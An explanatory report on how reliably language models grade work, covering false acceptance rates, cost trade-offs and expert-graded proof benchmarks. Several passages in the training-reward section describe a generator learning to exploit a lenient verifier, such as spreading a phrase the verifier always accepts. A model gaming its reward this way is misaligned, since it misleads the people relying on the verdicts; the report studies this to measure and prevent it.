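# How reliable language models are as graders and verifiers: false acceptance rates across model tiers and prices

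## What a language-model verifier does and how its errors are counted

A language-model verifier is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads a piece of work and accepts or rejects it. The work may be an exam answer, a mathematical proof, a legal memo, a computer program or a claim with a citation. Whoever produced the work, usually another language model but sometimes a person, is called the generator. Researchers also call the verifier a judge or a grader. Some verifiers return a score, which becomes a decision to accept or reject once someone sets a pass mark.

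A verifier's verdicts have several uses. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and where no simple program can mark the answers, a model's score is the share that a verifier accepts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) treats the verifier as a measuring instrument and points out that replacing it can change a score even when the answers stay the same. A verifier can also act as a filter. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies a set-up in which a generator keeps producing answers to a problem until the verifier accepts one. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a reward, the verdict can be the reward itself, often computed from a rubric, a list of separately checked requirements. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer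 and colleagues, 2026) warns that a judge that passes bad citations will train the generator to exploit that leniency. Sometimes a person sees that the verifier accepted an output and checks no further.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and was an early systematic study of the practice. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts about which of two chatbot answers was better in 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. But in a test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Each question was tried twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

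### Three kinds of checking

How hard verification is depends on what the verifier is given. It is easiest when the model can compare the candidate answer with a reference answer, a solution that somebody already trusts. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave each model an Olympiad problem, a correct proof and the candidate proof, and suggests that having the correct proof saves the judge work. Even a reference the judge wrote itself can help. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the mathematics questions separately and then showed it its own solutions while it graded, its failures fell from 14 to 3. Asking it to solve and grade in one go left 6 failures, because it often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading.

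In the second kind of task, the verifier checks a claim against a supplied document. Leung and colleagues give the example of a sentence that describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and links to an online calculus textbook. The verifier has to decide whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. This source is relevant because the page covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum. Checking this takes careful reading but little knowledge of calculus. A true claim should also fail if the page never mentions it.

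In reference-free checking, the verifier sees only the task and the work to be checked. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested models this way on competition proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* The verifier has to find any flaw itself, and it can fail by filling a gap in the proof with its own argument and then passing the result. An error rate measured on one kind of task is poor evidence about another. Grayzel, for example, explicitly claims no transfer from checking with a reference to checking without one.

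### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Counting a verifier's errors requires a set of items already known to be correct or wrong. A labelled error is an item that expert grading or an answer key has shown to be wrong, or a correct item that somebody altered to make it wrong (a planted error). Each checked item then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it is correct and whether the verifier accepts it.

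| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct item | *a* | *b* |
| Incorrect item | *c* | *d* |

The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect items that the verifier accepts, *c*/(*c*+*d*). The false rejection rate is the share of correct items that it rejects, *b*/(*a*+*b*). The base rate is the share of all items that are correct. It affects precision, the share of accepted items that are correct, but not the two error rates, provided the kind of items stays the same.

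An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A generator produces 1,000 items, of which 75 are wrong, and a verifier accepts 96% of the good items and 75% of the bad ones. It therefore accepts 888 good items and rejects 37, and it accepts 56 bad items (rounding down) and rejects 19. The table compares this verifier with one that accepts every item without reading it. In the formulas, *n* is the total number of items.

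| Measure | Formula | Verifier | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | *c*/(*c*+*d*) | 75% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | *b*/(*a*+*b*) | 4% | 0% |
| Accuracy | (*a*+*d*)/*n* | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Precision | *a*/(*a*+*c*) | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½[*a*/(*a*+*b*) + *d*/(*c*+*d*)] | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2*a*/(2*a*+*b*+*c*) | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | (*p*ₒ−*p*ₑ)/(1−*p*ₑ) | 0.24 | 0 |

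In the last row, *p*ₒ is the observed agreement with the labels, or accuracy, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the verifier accepts and how often items are correct. It equals [(*a*+*b*)(*a*+*c*) + (*c*+*d*)(*b*+*d*)]/*n*².

So the verifier is right about 91% of the time but misses three out of four errors. It also scores lower on both accuracy and F1 than the rule that accepts everything without reading it. These numbers are realistic. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models check feedback on students' Python programs, where about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Accuracy can also mislead when most items are failures. In one of Grayzel's samples, 71.5% of the proofs were failures, so a rule that fails every proof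 agrees with the human graders 71.5% of the time.

F1 is misleading because its formula omits *d*, the number of errors correctly rejected, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balanced Accuracy*. Treating rejection rather than acceptance as the positive class changes F1 for the same thousand verdicts from 0.95 to 0.29.

Kappa does better, since any constant rule scores zero, but it too shifts with the base rate. With 10 errors in the thousand instead of 75, and the same two error rates, kappa falls from 0.24 to about 0.08. Balanced accuracy does not change, so Collot and colleagues recommend it, along with the closely related Youden's J, which equals one minus the false acceptance rate (FAR) minus the false rejection rate (FRR). If a share *x* of a generator's work is correct, the verifier will accept a share (1−FRR)·*x* + FAR·(1−*x*). The slope of that line is J. In the example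 J is 0.21, so a true gap of 10 percentage points between two generators would appear on a benchmark as a gap of about 2 points. This assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on both generators' work. Jain and colleagues make the same assumption and call it a strong one.

In one of Collot and colleagues' real cases, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Converted into error rates, the results show that judge A let through 24% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean responses, while judge B let through 43% and wrongly flagged 8%. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge, which seems right for their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave. But A caught 16 more violations and also raised 64 more false alarms,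 so somebody who has to deal with each alarm by hand might reasonably choose B. Reporting the two rates separately lets readers weigh the errors for their own purpose, whereas any single score fixes the weighting in advance.

Lu and colleagues also define verifier gain, which is precision minus the generator's own accuracy. This is the most that repeated sampling with the verifier as a filter can add to accuracy in the long run, and in the example it is 1.6 points. Leung and colleagues report pass-rate drift, the share of items the judge passes minus the share that deserve to pass. Drift can be small even when false acceptances and false rejections are both common, because they cancel out. In the example it is under 2 points. Self-consistency is how often a verifier repeats its verdict on the same item. Naik and colleagues measure it by asking three times and counting the items on which all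 three answers match. A verifier that accepts everything is perfectly self-consistent, so this measure doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct.

### "Positive" means different things in different studies

Most papers name the four cells with terms from medical testing: true and false positives, true and false negatives. But "positive" can mean "this work is good" or "this work has a fault", so "false positive rates" from different papers can measure opposite errors. When a judge passes a flawed proof, Grayzel calls it a false positive, while Naik and colleagues, working partly on the same set of graded proofs, call it a false negative. Leung and colleagues and Lu and colleagues follow Grayzel's usage. In Collot and colleagues' safety case, the violation is the positive, so a missed violation is a false negative.

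"Precision" has a similar problem. Jain and colleagues use it for the share of a generator's output that is valid, which is the base rate as defined above. Studies also differ on what counts as correct. The graded proofs carry marks from 0 to 7. Grayzel counts 6 and 7 as a pass, while Naik and colleagues count only 7 in their main analysis, so accepting a proof marked 6 is correct in the first study and a false acceptance in the second. From here on, this report gives all such results as false acceptance and false rejection rates, whatever the original papers called them.

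### What "cheap" means

Checking happens in bulk, so price matters, and people sort models into rough tiers by the cost of a call. "Frontier" models are the most capable and usually the most expensive. "Cheap" models cost far less, roughly ten to a hundred times less per verdict in Grayzel's comparison. "Cheap" can refer to four different quantities, and it is not always clear which one a study uses.

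Providers advertise their prices per token. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and providers bill separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) lists October 2026 prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, $4 and $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and $0.15 and $0.60 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-6 Astra's output price is about 83 times that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

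The cost of a verdict is the number of input tokens times their price, plus the number of output tokens times theirs. Reasoning models write long hidden passages of "thinking" before they answer, and the provider bills for those too. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models on nine sets of tasks and found that the model with the lower listed price cost more in total in 21.8% of 252 comparisons. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more to run. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) cites a later version of the study that found reversals in roughly a third of 336 comparisons. The tasks mostly involved answering questions rather than checking answers, so the exact shares may not hold for verifiers, although their cost is calculated the same way.

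Model size, the number of adjustable parameters, is a separate measure from price. In Grayzel's trial, 200 verdicts cost $0.32 from GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters, $0.71 from Gemma-4-31B, which is roughly a quarter of the size, and $32.45 from Claude Opus 4.7.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. It does not change the price per token, but it can change the total cost. The effort variants of GPT-5.6, for example, all share one token price (*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, 2026). In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that, on tasks a model solved at every setting, the highest could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Grayzel paid $7.07 for 200 verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting and $28.61 at high. Effort can also change the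 verdicts, substantially for some models, so identifying a verifier requires both the model's name and its effort setting. This applies even when a request omits the setting, because defaults differ. Moon found that the GPT-5.6 models then run at medium effort, while the documented default for Claude Fable 5 is high.

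## What a false acceptance rate implies for the results that are accepted

Someone who relies on a verifier usually sees only the items it accepted, and wants to know how many of them are correct. That share, the precision, follows from the base rate *x* and the two error rates (FAR and FRR). Correct items contribute (1−FRR)·*x* to what the verifier accepts and wrong ones contribute FAR·(1−*x*), so

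precision = (1−FRR)·*x* / [(1−FRR)·*x* + FAR·(1−*x*)].

The table gives the result for two verifiers that both accept 90% of correct items.

| False acceptance rate | Precision when 50% of the work is correct | Precision when 10% is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 28% | 76% | 26% |

The values in the last column are low because wrong items far outnumber correct ones. Of 1,000 items, 100 are correct and 900 are wrong, so the more lenient verifier accepts 90 correct items and 252 wrong ones.

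False rejections hardly affect precision here. If the lenient verifier never rejected a correct item, its precision on the poor batch would rise only from 26% to 28%. Halving its false acceptance rate to 14% would raise precision to 42%.

The formula simplifies by holding the error rates fixed while the base rate varies. A better generator makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that false acceptance rates rose with the generator's ability on three programming benchmarks. When this happens, precision improves by less than the table suggests.

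The verifier gain of Lu and colleagues, precision minus the base rate, follows from the same quantities. If *s* is the share of all items that the verifier accepts, some algebra gives

gain = *x*(1−*x*)·J / *s*,

where J is Youden's index, one minus both error rates. Filtering therefore helps only if J is positive. It also helps little when the generator is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With 10% of the work correct, the gain is 40 percentage points for the stricter verifier in the table and 16 for the lenient one.

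### Sampling until the verifier accepts

If a generator is often wrong, an obvious remedy is to let it try again until the verifier accepts an answer. For a single problem with independent attempts, Iyengar gives the exact probability of ending up with a correct answer after at most *N* attempts:

precision × [1 − (1−*s*)^*N*].

The bracketed term is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the whole expression approaches precision and never exceeds it. The next table applies the formula to a generator that is right 10% of the time. Its two imperfect verifiers are the ones from the first table.

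| Attempts allowed | Perfect verifier | FAR 10% | FAR 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 27% | 22% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% | 26% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% | 26% |

More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept an answer, but they don't change the chance that an accepted answer is correct. After ten attempts, the lenient verifier has accepted an answer in 98% of cases, and about 74% of those answers are wrong. It stops after 2.9 attempts on average, compared with 5.6 for the stricter verifier and 10 for a perfect one, so it would look more efficient if judged by computing costs alone.

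*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that if a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the precision a weak model reaches after filtering, no number of attempts lets the weak model catch up, even if computation is free. In the example above, any model that is right more than 26% of the time beats the weak generator paired with the lenient verifier. The paper tested this on programming tasks, using a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the standard of correctness. Several weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with resampling. The argument also applies when the verifier is a language model, as long as its false acceptance rate is above zero and resampling cannot reduce it.

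Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a program accepted on a later attempt is less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58% of the tasks are easy, and Llama gets them right on 87% of attempts. The rest are hard, and it gets them right on 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 84% are correct. This share falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, because the tasks that remain after a rejection are mostly hard.

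By the third attempt, an acceptance is more likely to be wrong than right. If accepting an error does as much harm as a correct program does good, it is better to stop after two attempts and return nothing. In the paper's experiments on real samples, when an error did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. When errors were harmful enough, the best limit was zero.

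### Stricter pass marks and repeated votes

So far the verifier's strictness has been fixed. If the verifier returns a score, its user can raise the pass mark and generate more attempts. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the limits of this approach from the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the pass mark changes.

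As the pass mark rises, both shares usually fall towards zero. What matters in the end is the ratio between them, which is the slope *k* of the curve at zero false acceptance. Precision then approaches

*k*·*x* / (*k*·*x* + 1 − *x*).

For a generator that is right 10% of the time, a slope of 9 limits accuracy to 50%, and raising that limit to 90% requires a slope of 81. If some pass mark admits a few correct answers and no wrong ones, accuracy reaches 100% with a finite amount of sampling. The same limit applies to the common alternative of drawing a fixed number of answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows how the generator's coverage, together with the ROC curve, determines how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

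Results from a few attempts depend on a different part of the curve, where the verifier accepts almost everything. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such results are compatible with eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. A short trial could therefore mislead a buyer who is comparing cheap and expensive verifiers. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B and the eight times larger Qwen3-32B did equally well as verifiers when the generator made few attempts, and a gap appeared only with more attempts.

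Another option is to ask the verifier several times and take the majority verdict. If every wrong answer has a 28% chance of passing each vote and every correct answer has a 90% chance, a majority of three lowers the false acceptance rate to 19% and raises precision on the poor batch from 26% to 36%. But if 40% of the wrong answers are plausible enough to pass 70% of votes and the rest never pass, the false acceptance rate is still 28% for a single vote but rises to 31% with a majority of three. Precision then falls slightly, to just under 26%, and verification costs three times as much.

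Iyengar states that, with many attempts, extra votes lower precision if they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Language-model judges met this condition on the competition problems of MATH-500 but not on the science questions of GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, so a second judge often accepted the same wrong answer as the first.

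### Verdicts as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, the verdicts change the generator. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a problem, compares each answer's reward with the group average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the average reward is 1−FRR for a correct answer and FAR for a wrong one, a difference of J.

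*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) explains that subtracting the group average removes the reward that all answers get regardless of quality, so J scales the remaining learning signal. J is 0.80 for the stricter verifier in the first table and 0.62 for the lenient one. The scaling is exact if the method only subtracts the average. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which adds another factor.

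Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the probability *p* of a wrong answer changes during such training. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

d*p*/d*t* = −η·(J/σ)·*p*²(1−*p*)²,

where η is the step size and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction:

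- If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer. A lower J slows this down, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.
- At zero the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and the model drifts.
- Below zero the verifier favours wrong answers, and training makes the model worse.

A test that flipped correct rewards at random produced the predicted change of direction at a J of zero. At a J of 0.3, the model ended up less accurate when all the errors were false acceptances than when all were false rejections.

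According to this theory, a mediocre verifier slows training but does not lower final accuracy, provided that training can run long enough. Many developers, however, add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles at a point that depends on J, so a poor verifier lowers final accuracy however long training runs.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that errors are random, meaning that every wrong answer to a problem has the same chance of being accepted and every correct answer has the same chance of being rejected. A verifier breaks this assumption if it is more likely to accept wrong answers with a particular style or mistake. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors systematic.

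Two theoretical results show why it matters whether a verifier's errors are random or repeat on the same answer. In Rad and colleagues' model, errors are random, so no wrong answer can reliably earn the full reward. The best strategy is to be correct, and accuracy climbs towards 100%. Dorner and colleagues consider a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so a wrong answer that passes once passes every time and earns as much as a correct one. They prove that as the penalty for leaving the original model shrinks to zero, the best policy produces the same answers as sampling until acceptance. Accuracy then stops at the verifier's precision, which is 26% for the generator that starts at 10% and is paired with the lenient verifier.

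The false acceptance rate can also rise during training. Suppose a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 2% of wrong answers contain it at first, so the false acceptance rate starts at 2% and J is close to 1. On a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, answers with the phrase always earn the reward, while other answers earn it much less often. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and the false acceptance rate rises towards 100%.

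In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, verifier errors that a model could learn to exploit stalled or ruined training, in some cases even when the errors were very rare at first. Systematically rejecting correct answers in a particular format only delayed training, because the model learned to avoid that format. Gupta and Joshi report that there is still no theory of exploitable errors comparable to the one for random errors. A high J measured before training is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

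### When a more expensive verifier pays

When each item is checked once, the choice between a cheap and an expensive verifier comes down to expected costs. Let L_A be the loss from accepting a wrong item and L_R the loss from rejecting a correct one. The expected cost per item is

price of the verdict + (1−*x*)·FAR·L_A + *x*·FRR·L_R.

The more expensive verifier pays when the price difference per item is smaller than the expected loss it avoids:

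price difference < (1−*x*)·(FAR_cheap − FAR_expensive)·L_A + *x*·(FRR_cheap − FRR_expensive)·L_R.

Suppose half the work is wrong, and the more expensive verifier has the same false rejection rate but a false acceptance rate 10 percentage points lower. The 10-point gap is an assumption, not a result from Grayzel's trial. The more expensive verifier would catch, on average, one extra error in every 20 items. If it costs 16 cents more per item, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B in that trial, each extra error caught costs 20 × $0.16 = $3.20. It is therefore worth its price if an accepted error costs more than $3.20, which is likely for an error in a legal filing but may not be true for one wrong label among a million.

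The break-even loss depends heavily on how much of the work is wrong. If only 10% is wrong, the expensive verifier catches one extra error per 100 items, and the break-even loss rises to $16. False rejections can also change it. In the original example, if the expensive verifier rejects 4 percentage points more of the correct items, at a loss of $1 each, the break-even loss rises from $3.20 to $3.60.

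The same calculation can show that no verifier is worth using. Suppose 99% of the work is correct and a free verifier has a false acceptance rate of 28% and a false rejection rate of 10%. In 1,000 items, it rejects about 7 of the 10 errors and 99 of the 990 good items. It is worth using only if an accepted error costs at least about 14 times as much as a rejected good item. Sending only doubtful items to a stronger check changes this calculation, and a later section covers experiments with this approach.

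Putting a price on errors also helps in choosing which model generates the answers. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) did this and found that, on difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models offered the better trade-off once a mistake cost more than $0.20. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) instead calculates the expected cost of generating one correct solution, which suits cases where someone can recognise and discard wrong solutions. If a verifier accepts some wrong solutions, their cost has to be added separately.

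All these calculations require known error rates, which cannot be derived from theory for a particular verifier on a particular kind of work. Iyengar estimates them from a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task. A single average can still be misleading, because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the task. Forecasts that used one pooled rate were wrong about how much extra verdicts would help.

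## Comparisons on mathematical proofs graded by experts

Competition mathematics is well suited to measuring these error rates because experts have graded thousands of proofs written by language models, and several research groups have run cheap and expensive verifiers on the same proofs. In most of these collections, the mistakes are the models' own errors rather than planted ones, so they are the kind found in practice. But experts sometimes disagree about whether a proof is complete, so some of the labels are wrong.

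### Cheap and frontier verifiers given a correct proof

Grayzel used IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 proofs of 30 Olympiad-style problems, each proof marked from 0 to 7 by an expert. The verifiers had a correct proof to compare with, but not the benchmark's detailed marking scheme for each problem. They gave each proof a mark of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as acceptance.

Three of the verifiers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Google's Gemma-4-31B, were cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were the frontier baselines. Grayzel picked the cheap models using one sample of 200 proofs, then compared all five verifiers on a new sample of 200, of which the experts had passed 57 and failed 143.

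The paper reports agreement with the experts and F1 for this sample, which together determine the number of false acceptances and false rejections. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, disagreed with the experts on 29 proofs and had an F1 of 0.785. Since F1 equals 2*a*/(2*a* + disagreements), where *a* is the number of correct proofs it accepted, *a* must be 53. It therefore rejected 4 of the 57 correct proofs, and its other 25 disagreements were false acceptances. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation.

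| Verifier | Cost of 200 verdicts | Agreement with experts | Wrong proofs accepted (of 143) | Correct proofs rejected (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.32 | 87.5% | 20 (14%) | 5 (9%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.70 | 86.0% | 16 (11%) | 12 (21%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $32.45 | 85.5% | 25 (17%) | 4 (7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | $28.61 | 84.0% | 26 (18%) | 6 (11%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default effort | $7.07 | 84.0% | 29 (20%) | 3 (5%) |
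| Gemma-4-31B | $0.71 | 79.5% | 36 (25%) | 5 (9%) |

Grayzel then tested for non-inferiority, which means ruling out that a cheap verifier is worse than an expensive one by more than a set margin, here 5 percentage points of agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts 2 points more often than Claude Opus 4.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 2 points worse to 6 points better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was half a point ahead of Opus, with an interval from 3.5 points worse to 4.5 points better. Both also passed the test against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma-4-31B did not pass, and was 6 points behind Opus, with an interval from 9.5 to 3 points behind.

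These results held in two stricter versions of the test. One resampled whole problems, because proofs of the same problem are not independent. The other also replaced each cheap verifier's score with its average over four runs. Averaging lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 87.5%, its best run, to 85.1%, about half a point below Opus. It raised DeepSeek's score above the figure in the table, to 88.1%.

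Agreement counts both false acceptances and false rejections, so the test does not directly limit the false acceptance rate. A five-point gap in agreement is 10 verdicts out of 200, and if all 10 were extra false acceptances, the false acceptance rate would be 7 points higher. That did not happen in this sample, where GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both accepted fewer wrong proofs than either frontier model. But models with nearly equal agreement can still make different errors. DeepSeek accepted 9 fewer wrong proofs than Opus and rejected 8 more correct ones.

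### Same price, different false acceptance rates

Grayzel also ran the three cheap verifiers on all 1,000 proofs, of which the experts passed 341 and failed 659. For this larger set the paper gives precision and recall, the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts. It does not tabulate false acceptance rates, but they follow from its figures. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

- Recall was 0.812, so it accepted 0.812 × 341 = 277 correct proofs.
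- Precision was 0.815, so it accepted 277 / 0.815 = 340 proofs altogether.
- That leaves 340 − 277 = 63 wrong proofs accepted, and 63 / 659 = 9.6%.

| Verifier | Cost of 200 verdicts | Proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.70 | 340 | 63 | 9.6% | 18.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.32 | 423 | 120 | 18.2% | 11.1% | 0.85 |
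| Gemma-4-31B | $0.71 | 508 | 183 | 27.8% | 4.7% | 0.84 |

The paper's text also states Gemma's 183 false acceptances, which confirms the arithmetic for that row.

DeepSeek and Gemma cost almost the same, but Gemma accepted 120 more wrong proofs and rejected 48 fewer correct ones. Wrong proofs made up 36% of those Gemma accepted, compared with 19% for DeepSeek.

Most of this gap arises because Gemma is less strict than DeepSeek. Their balanced accuracies are within about two points of each other, so they are similarly good at telling correct proofs from wrong ones. On the 600 proofs that Grayzel had kept out of all earlier analysis, the paper's figures for accepting a proof only when both models accept it are identical to those for DeepSeek alone, which means that Gemma accepted every proof that DeepSeek accepted. It also accepted 109 others, of which 76 were wrong. The derived false acceptance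 rates on these 600 proofs were 9% for DeepSeek, 19% for GPT-OSS-120B and 29% for Gemma, almost the same as on the full set.

Grayzel chose Gemma and DeepSeek partly because their biases offset each other. On the sample used for selection, Gemma's marks averaged about half a point too high and DeepSeek's about 0.8 points too low. Two models picked at random from the same price tier might differ less, so the comparison doesn't show how much verifiers at one price usually differ.

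DeepSeek's strictness does appear in independent data. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts mark the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. When the models were given a correct solution and a marking scheme, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's marks averaged 0.7 points below the experts', while those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 1.35 points above and Qwen3.5-27B's 1.7 above. DeepSeek also agreed best with the experts among the four models compared, scoring 0.59 against Gemini's 0.45 on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

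A verifier's false acceptance rate varies more from one collection of proofs to another than its strictness relative to other verifiers. Grayzel repeated the trial on ProofBench, a different collection of 435 expert-graded proofs, with the same prompt, settings and pass mark. Calculated the same way, the false acceptances among the 341 wrong proofs were 16 for DeepSeek (5%), 28 for Gemma (8%) and 38 for GPT-OSS-120B (11%). Gemma's rate was less than a third of what it had been, perhaps because the wrong proofs in ProofBench were easier to recognise. DeepSeek now rejected 37 of the 94 correct proofs. The ranking of the three by kappa reversed, with Gemma moving from last to first and DeepSeek from first to last.

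Many of the accepted wrong proofs were mostly correct. On IMO-GradingBench, all three cheap verifiers accepted the same 45 wrong proofs, and the experts had given 32 of these a 4 or 5. The verifiers could not give a 4 or 5, so they had to choose between 1 and 6 for a mostly correct proof with a gap. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, mark 25 of the 45 without seeing earlier marks, and its marks agreed with the cheap verifiers' on 10. Some of the measured false acceptance rate therefore reflects the coarse scale and debatable labels, but a proof with a gap is still a failure for anyone who needs a complete one.

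### Verifiers without a correct proof

Naik and colleagues studied almost the same question and found less favourable results for cheap models. They used IMO-GradingBench and two similar collections, but gave the models no reference solution and, where the proofs carried marks, used the stricter pass mark of 7. They tested two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four small open-weight models, GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. Each model judged every proof three times under each of three prompts.

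Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, a gap that Naik and colleagues call relatively small. On average, the small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Balanced accuracy averages the two kinds of error, so it shows a difference of only 6 or 7 points between the groups. In a batch with 659 wrong proofs, the small models would accept about 88 more of them on average than the frontier models.

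The frontier models also differed in how often they accepted flawed proofs. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort accepted 14%.

The small models were also up to 25% less self-consistent. Even the most consistent of them, Qwen3.5-122B, trailed the least consistent frontier model by about 7.6%. A flawed proof that an inconsistent verifier rejects on one run has a fair chance of passing on the next, which gives an advantage to anyone who can resubmit work.

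Changing the prompt could change the error rates more than changing the model did. A prompt that had the verifier check the proof step by step and judge strictly brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but largely by making them reject correct proofs too. It lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3%. The small models accepted more flawed proofs than the frontier models under all three prompts.

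To find out why, Naik and colleagues read the explanations that verifiers gave for accepting flawed proofs. They describe two patterns, illustrated with GPT-OSS-120B but common in all the models:

- **Repeating the flawed step.** A proof combines several inequalities in a way that is not valid. The verifier works through the same combination, makes the same mistake and confirms the result.
- **Silently repairing the proof.** A proof leaves out some of the cases it needs to cover. The verifier notices what is missing, supplies an argument of its own and marks the proof as correct.

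Silent repair is the odder failure because it takes some mathematical skill. The verifier checks whether the statement can be proved instead of whether the given proof proves it. Naik and colleagues argue that small models mostly have the ability to find errors but don't reliably use it. As evidence, they report that GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 errors when given 12 specialised prompts, counting an error as found if at least one prompt caught it. A later section covers how such prompts perform when the model must also accept correct proofs.

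### Price and accuracy in the Open Proof Corpus

An earlier study, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), also showed that price is a poor guide to a verifier's reliability. Thirteen experts, all former Olympiad contestants or finalists in national selection, labeled 5,062 model-written proofs correct or incorrect. The study then tested verifiers on 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct, without giving them a reference solution. The models are now old, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

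| Verifier | Accuracy on one pass | Cost for the test set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | $117.77 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | $104.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | $135.47 |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | $29.57 |
| o3 | 83.1% | $93.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | $3.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | $27.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | $28.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | $20.33 |

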